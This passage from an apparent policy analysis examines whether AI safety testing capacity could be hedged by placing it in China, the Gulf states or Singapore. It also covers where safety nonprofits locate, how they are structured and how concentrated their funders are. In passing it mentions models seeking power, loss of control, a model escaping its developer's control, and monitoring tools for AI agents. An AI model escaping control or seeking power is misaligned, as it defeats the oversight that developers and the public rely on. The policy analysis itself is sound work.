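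China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When its researchers asked a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) about Taiwan's democratisation, the model answered that there was no such thing. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also helped with the standard. Singer had treated that pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree that safeguards against catastrophe are needed. Companies can hold that view and still enforce political limits, since the same staff can test for bioweapons and for political dissent.

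Chinese scientists can speak bluntly about catastrophic risk. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and one of CnAISDA's founders, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that, in its own monitoring of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*).

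But these warnings do not contradict the state. President Xi Jinping himself called for measures "to forestall loss of control" in July 2026, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Publishing a finding that embarrassed the military or a favoured company would be a harder test of independence. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, so research tends to follow national goals.

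Chinese findings reach foreign readers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and two of CnAISDA's leading figures have signed warnings alongside Western scientists. It is less likely that an American developer would delay a release because of a Chinese test, and much less likely that it would hand over an unreleased model for Chinese testing.

The fourth condition is the weakest. The standard uses two ordinary safety methods, filtering training data and red teaming, to enforce censorship. CCID, an industrial research centre and member of CnAISDA, provides testing services to the military industry. Its role in the association may be only administrative, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to speak for industrial development.

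### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf monarchies have money and ambition in AI and face few of the electoral risks that democracies do. Their written policies on safety are general. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published AI Ethics Principles in 2023, and the UAE government issued a charter on AI in 2024. Both include safety among their principles, but neither creates a body to test frontier models.

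The larger problem with these countries as hedges is their closeness to the United States. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI covering government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). G42, the UAE's main AI company, had joined an alliance started by the American chipmaker Nvidia in July (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Both states also buy American chips for their data centres under export licences from Washington.

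The UAE government wants its AI standards to match American ones. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in decisions about controlling AI so that the rules are "synchronized" rather than imposed. If the American government turned against safety testing, a UAE institute following the same standards would probably lose its purpose at the same time.

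*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported on 16 November that the UAE, Qatar and Singapore had signed an American-led declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed it too. On this subject, the three supposed outsiders have made the same commitment to Washington as its democratic allies.

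### Singapore

Singapore meets the conditions best. Its institute co-led the safety network's third joint test. In an earlier pilot, the network used Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, alongside Britain's Inspect (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Singapore's government was also one of the few that could host researchers from both American and Chinese institutions in 2025. That April, it brought them together with others to agree a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus.

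One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so an electoral wave is less likely to disrupt its institute than one in London or Paris. But placing capacity there offers little protection against pressure from Washington, because Singapore depends heavily on trade and on American technology companies, and its institute needs American developers' cooperation to get early access to their models.

| State | Academic freedom, end of 2025 | Official work on AI safety | Exposure to Washington |
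|---|---|---|---|
| China | Lowest 10% | CnAISDA represents China abroad; CAICT and others test models | Low, apart from limits on chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Lowest 10% | Ethics principles | High, through chips |
| UAE | 10–20% from the bottom | Charter on AI | High, through chips, OpenAI and the declaration |
| Singapore | 30–40% from the bottom, like the United States | Institute at a university; joint tests | High, through trade, model access and the declaration |

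The outsider in the calculation had to be independent of Washington and have capacity like the British institute's. None of the four states meets both conditions. The most independent one has the least similar capacity, and the one with the most similar capacity is not independent of Washington.

### Shocks without elections

A government that does not depend on elections can still change course, often faster than a democracy. In December 2022, after almost three years, China dropped most of its strict Covid controls within weeks. It also softened its draft regulation on generative AI before publishing the final version in July 2023, because, according to Singer and colleagues, the leadership wanted economic growth. Long-serving rulers make ordinary changes of government rarer, but policy may change without warning, and researchers who object have few courts, newspapers or opposition parties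 to help them.

China may also share more of the West's political shocks than its different system suggests. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests of whether models seek power. Its May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations (false statements by models), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. The update came within months of the American and British institutes' changes of direction. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to the benchmark (*AI Safety in China #26*), and American and British policy also moved back towards safety that year.

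One benchmark is weak evidence, and CnAISDA's launch in the same week as the Paris summit suggests the opposite. But competition is a plausible common cause, because governments competing in AI all have a reason to cut testing when the competition intensifies. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China's leaders gave more priority to AI as a source of growth, much as Western governments were doing.

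American policy can also affect China through chip export limits, which leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety evaluation as well as training. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* includes both shortages in its definition of computing scarcity.

### How far to commit

Placing capacity in another state can mean anything from swapping reports to moving an institute there. The risks rise with each step.

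| Commitment | What would survive a shock in the West | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging findings | Published results and test methods | Selective or misleading results |
| Joint work on chosen topics | Common standards, and people who know how to use them | Leaks of sensitive methods |
| Funding local researchers | A trained team | State pressure on the team, or on the funder at home |
| Moving an institution | Staff, tools and records in one place | Lost independence and lost access to models |

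Exchanging findings takes few resources and is easy to stop. The United States and China have begun to do this on a small scale. In May 2026 their leaders agreed on new talks, and in September the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). By 17 November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

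Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any topic that rivals might work on together. Could the work advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software? They then apply these questions to four areas.

Verification and protocols look like easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, without learning much else. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is harder because computers and software built for safety research can also help develop more capable systems. In evaluations, the techniques that reveal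 a model's full abilities can also improve it, and testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks may require secret knowledge.

The easier kind has Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

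If the British and American institutes closed, the world would most need another body that could evaluate dangerous capabilities, and that ability is among the hardest to share with a rival. Work on verification and protocols would survive in China, but it would not replace the lost testing. Rivals could still work together on parts of evaluation, such as making tests more reliable or checking models in several languages.

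**Funding local researchers** builds skills that outlast the grant, but foreign money can get the researchers into trouble. Since 2017 China has required foreign non-profits to register with the police and find an official sponsor. Grants would face fewer obstacles in Singapore.

Moving an institute to China, the UAE or Saudi Arabia makes little sense. In 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold back models from the institute of Britain, a close ally, and it would be far stricter about one in Beijing. An institute in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh might keep more access, but only while Washington approved of it. If the main risk is a hostile government at home, Singapore is the only one of the four states that could plausibly take the institute in.

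### Objections and replies

One ethical objection is that safety research helps authoritarian governments control what people read. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve gas teaches developers how to make it refuse questions about Taiwan. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (Human Rights in China, 2026) warns that political requirements are becoming part of China's technical standards for AI. The usual reply is that Chinese companies already know how to censor their models, so foreign cooperation adds little. This is true of well-known methods but less convincing for new ones. Cooperation on incident reports or on securing models against theft avoids most of the problem.

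A second objection is that partnership makes a repressive state look more respectable, because its officials can point to foreign visitors as evidence that their version of "safety" is the normal one. Partners can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by publishing their own definition of safety and refusing work on political content. Local staff who insisted on that definition would be in more danger than visitors, who can leave the country.

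The security objection is that a rival will learn more than it reveals, but former American officials who spoke to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argued that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The two governments can hardly both learn more than they reveal, but they can both benefit if the talks prevent an accident. Experts interviewed by Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, saw the most room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity.

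Work with China could also provoke the shock it is meant to insure against. Leicht thinks some safety advocacy abroad already damages the movement's standing in Washington, and a partnership in Beijing would be an easier target. If it raised the probability of the common shock from 10% to 13%, with u at 34%, the chance of having no usable body would be 10.3%, slightly worse than having no outsider.

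### Safety in China for its own sake

The best reason to support safety work in China may be to reduce the risks from Chinese models, rather than to hedge against political risk. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models and release many of them for anyone to download. If one of those models helped someone make a pathogen, or escaped its developer's control, the harm would spread beyond China. Chinese testers are best placed to catch such faults early because they can reach the developers and their regulators.

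A body that exists to make Chinese models safer needs Chinese developers to act on its results, even if American developers don't trust them. It can get Chinese developers to act partly in private, but it must still be able to tell a powerful company that its model is dangerous.

In the model, a Chinese body with a 40% risk of failing has a 60% chance of surviving a political cycle and doing its ordinary work on Chinese models. It serves as a backup for the West only if it survives, the other four fail and it can replace them. With u at 34%, the chance of that is about 2%. Hedging is therefore the stronger reason only if replacing the lost Western bodies is worth more than about 29 times as much as a cycle of ordinary testing in China. Someone who thinks the last working evaluator would be extremely valuable could accept that figure.

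The direct benefit of Chinese safety work does not depend on how closely Western governments' political risks are correlated. A funder who doubted every correlation estimate would still have a reason to support Chinese work on loss of control or biological misuse, and could judge that work by whether Chinese developers changed their models.

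## Where AI safety nonprofits and evaluators choose to locate

A government sets up its safety institute at home, but a nonprofit or private evaluator can choose its country and move later. If political risk mattered a lot to these organizations, some would move or spread out and give it as the reason. Several have spread out, but mostly for other reasons. Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and LawZero opened or announced five offices in 2025 and 2026, three of them in the United States.

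### The reasons they give

The evaluator METR works from Berkeley, across the bay from the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. It has piloted risk assessments with both companies, and with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies give it access to models and free use of them. The location is expensive. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year for work on site. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is also in Berkeley.

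Apollo Research has kept its London office while expanding in the United States. It had three people in its San Francisco office in May 2026 and aimed to have at least ten there by the end of the year, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It also planned to open an office in Washington that June, in response to "significantly increased US government interest in our work".

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which does policy research and trains people for policy jobs, moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the move made it easier to work with "key stakeholders in the UK and beyond", and announces a Washington office for its fellowships and its growing team there. The British government's institute, UK AISI, had similar motives when it expanded to California. Its *Announcing our San Francisco office* mentions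 hiring, working with the American institute and contact with other researchers.

None of these organizations mentions political risk when explaining its choice of city. The two Washington offices put their organizations closer to the government that disrupted safety testing most in 2026. The organizations' silence about political risk is weak evidence that they don't care about it, because a charity that needs American donors and developers gains nothing by saying publicly that it fears the American government. But their choice of cities fits the reasons they give.

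Two more nonprofits, SaferAI and CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety), are in Paris. They are close to the EU institutions that write and enforce the AI Act. The 2027 French presidential election could affect both nonprofits at once.

LawZero is the only body that clearly plans for political pressure. Yoshua Bengio founded it in Montreal to build "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could monitor AI agents. At its launch, LawZero (2025) said it had chosen to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". That was a reason for its legal form, but it is in Montreal because it grew out of Mila, the research institute there that Bengio also founded.

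Fifteen months later, LawZero accepted C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. It is several times the US$30 million that LawZero first raised from donors (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*), and it shifts much of LawZero's dependence from American philanthropy to two governments. Losing Canadian support would probably hurt LawZero more than losing German support, because a data centre is harder to move than staff.

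The two governments did consider political risk. In February 2026 they formed an alliance to "reduce strategic technology dependencies", and their joint declaration named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). LawZero's funders therefore brought concern about dependence on foreign technology into its plans.

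### Legal homes

An organisation's legal home can differ from where most of its people work. GovAI's main office is in London, but its parent organisation is a tax-exempt American charity, a 501(c)(3), according to the footer of GovAI's *Team* page. The British part is a subsidiary set up as a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. GovAI does not explain this arrangement, but American donors can normally claim a tax deduction only for gifts to American charities.

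This structure gives GovAI some protection in both countries. If the US government revoked the parent's tax exemption, the British company could still employ people and hold a lease, but it would lose any money that came through the parent. Two of its three directors also work for GovAI, so it could not easily act alone if the parent were in trouble.

Two sister organisations are harder to close at once than a single organisation. The Astralis Foundation, a funder, consists of a British nonprofit and a Swedish foundation, and neither is described as the other's subsidiary. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has gone further by turning its advanced AI programme into a separate foundation called Arq. *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* attributes this to the speed of the field, which "warrants its own dedicated institutional home". The split also means that a financial crisis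 at one body would no longer close the other.

In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had been a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money and handles administration for others. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a company could meet it on a larger scale. Investors led by 50Y funded its first products.

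Apollo can now earn money from customers, and it has no charitable status for a hostile tax authority to remove. But investors expect a return, and some potential customers are the companies whose models Apollo evaluates. Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. They will be a minority on a board of either three or six.

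### A few donors behind many offices

Offices in different countries can share a financial risk if the same donors support them. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main funders give to AI safety. The figures are partly guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
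|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | 7% |

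Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, and Moskovitz's personal contribution to the Survival and Flourishing Fund make up about 70% of the expected total for 2026. The Swiss funder Macroscopic, Astralis, and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn's part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund make up about 13%. The rest comes from funds with mixed or unclear sources.

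The effective number used earlier for countries also applies to funders. If funders decide independently, it is one divided by the sum of their squared shares, which gives 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the 2026 figure falls to 1.5.

Even an effective number of 3.0 overstates how many funders are available to evaluators. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and by November 2026 it had not published a list of the AI safety grants it had been finalising in June. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation raises Coefficient Giving's share to 62% and lowers the effective number of funders to 2.4.

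New funds do not always bring new donors. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn had funded, added Moskovitz as a second donor. Both men also support Lightcone Commons, a fund launched that year.

GovAI thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview for their support, so its offices in London and Washington rely on the same few sources. METR has its staff in one place but a much wider range of funders, including American foundations, Astralis, a German donation fund and the British AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the EU AI Office, and its list of supporters does not include Coefficient Giving. METR may therefore be financially safer than GovAI, despite having only one location.

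Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argues against relying on one funder in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). He says the best test of funding concentration is whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if it left, and that often nobody could. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He adds that the collapse of the FTX Foundation, which relied on a cryptocurrency fortune, did great damage even though the foundation provided only a small part of the money.

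Lewars says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Manifund's figures support this for most funders but not for the largest, since Longview gave about a seventh as much in 2025. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory business and a small fund that would gain if donors spread their money.

Lewars is especially concerned by the objection that more funders mean more chances of a bad grant. When funders can act alone, a harmful project needs only one enthusiast to go ahead. He replies that this supports having a handful of large funders who compare notes, rather than a single one. He thinks the people who could create such funders include Anthropic's co-founders and the OpenAI Foundation, whose money METR's rules would largely exclude.

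### What moving can and cannot protect

Moving to another country changes which tax authority, charity regulator and immigration service a body has to deal with. That helps in three situations.

The first is a hostile **tax or charity ruling**. An organisation with an independent entity abroad could still receive grants there. Getting money from American donors would remain difficult, because a private foundation that gives to a foreign organisation must either check that the organisation resembles an American charity or monitor how it spends the money.

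A move can also help with government contracts. METR gets only a small part of its income from one, so losing it would do little harm. Such contracts matter more to companies that want to sell evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect some buyers, especially those who run critical infrastructure, to insist on domestic evaluators. A firm with a British office may qualify for work that a purely American one could not get.

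The third is a **restriction on foreign staff**. Apollo Research offers visa sponsorship and transfers between its offices, and *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* lists every role as open to people in either London or San Francisco. If the United States stopped issuing visas to researchers, Apollo could still hire them in London, but they would find it harder to visit the developers in California.

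Moving does not secure access to models, since American developers and the US government can withhold them from a tester anywhere. Nor does it protect against a funder's own troubles. Suppose a body has two offices, each with an independent 20% risk of closing, and one main funder with a 10% chance of stopping its support. Everything closes if the funder leaves, or if it stays and both offices fail:

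0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.136, or 13.6%

A third office in another country would lower this to 10.7%, while a second independent funder who could keep the body going alone would lower it to 5.0%. For a body like GovAI, a second funder would probably do more good than another office.

### Cheaper forms of protection

None of the organizations described here has moved its base to another country. Without moving, an organization can open a second office, register a legal entity abroad and leave it dormant, or publish its tools and methods for others to use.

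| Option | Main cost | Shocks it covers | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full relocation | New premises, visas, and staff who refuse to move | Tax rulings, visa limits and lost contracts in the old country | Politics in the new country, model access, donors |
| Second office | Rent, management and local payroll | Visa limits, closure of one office | Model access, donors, rulings against a shared parent |
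| Dormant legal entity | Registration, accounts and directors | Tax or charity rulings, if it has its own board | Staff, model access, donors |
| Open publication | Documentation and upkeep | Closure of the body for any reason | Staff, model access, secret tests |

GovAI's accounts give a rough idea of what a move costs. In 2025 it spent $11.9 million, about 20% of it ($2.4 million) on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office for a move within England. An international move would add visas and severance pay, and would take evaluators away from the developers they work with.

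A second office can start small. At METR's advertised salaries, three people would cost between $0.9 million and $1.5 million a year, and ten between $2.9 million and $5.0 million. Much of this is not an extra cost, because the organisation would have to pay the same people wherever they worked. The second office adds rent, administration and time spent coordinating across time zones.

A dormant entity probably costs thousands of dollars a year, but it may be of little use when a shock hits. It needs a bank account, charitable status where that matters, and permission to sponsor foreign workers, each of which can take months to get. Immigration authorities may also doubt that a company with no staff is a real employer. One or two employees and a small grant of its own would make the entity much more useful at modest cost.

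Of the four options, only publication helps if the organisation disappears. METR designed an early version of a policy in which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show models becoming more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Those policies would outlast METR, but companies would then be judging their own results.

Companies have less reason to publish everything. When Apollo became a company, it bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, and it now sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents. Apollo says it will keep publishing research on monitoring. But if the company failed, any tools it had kept private would go to its creditors or a buyer.
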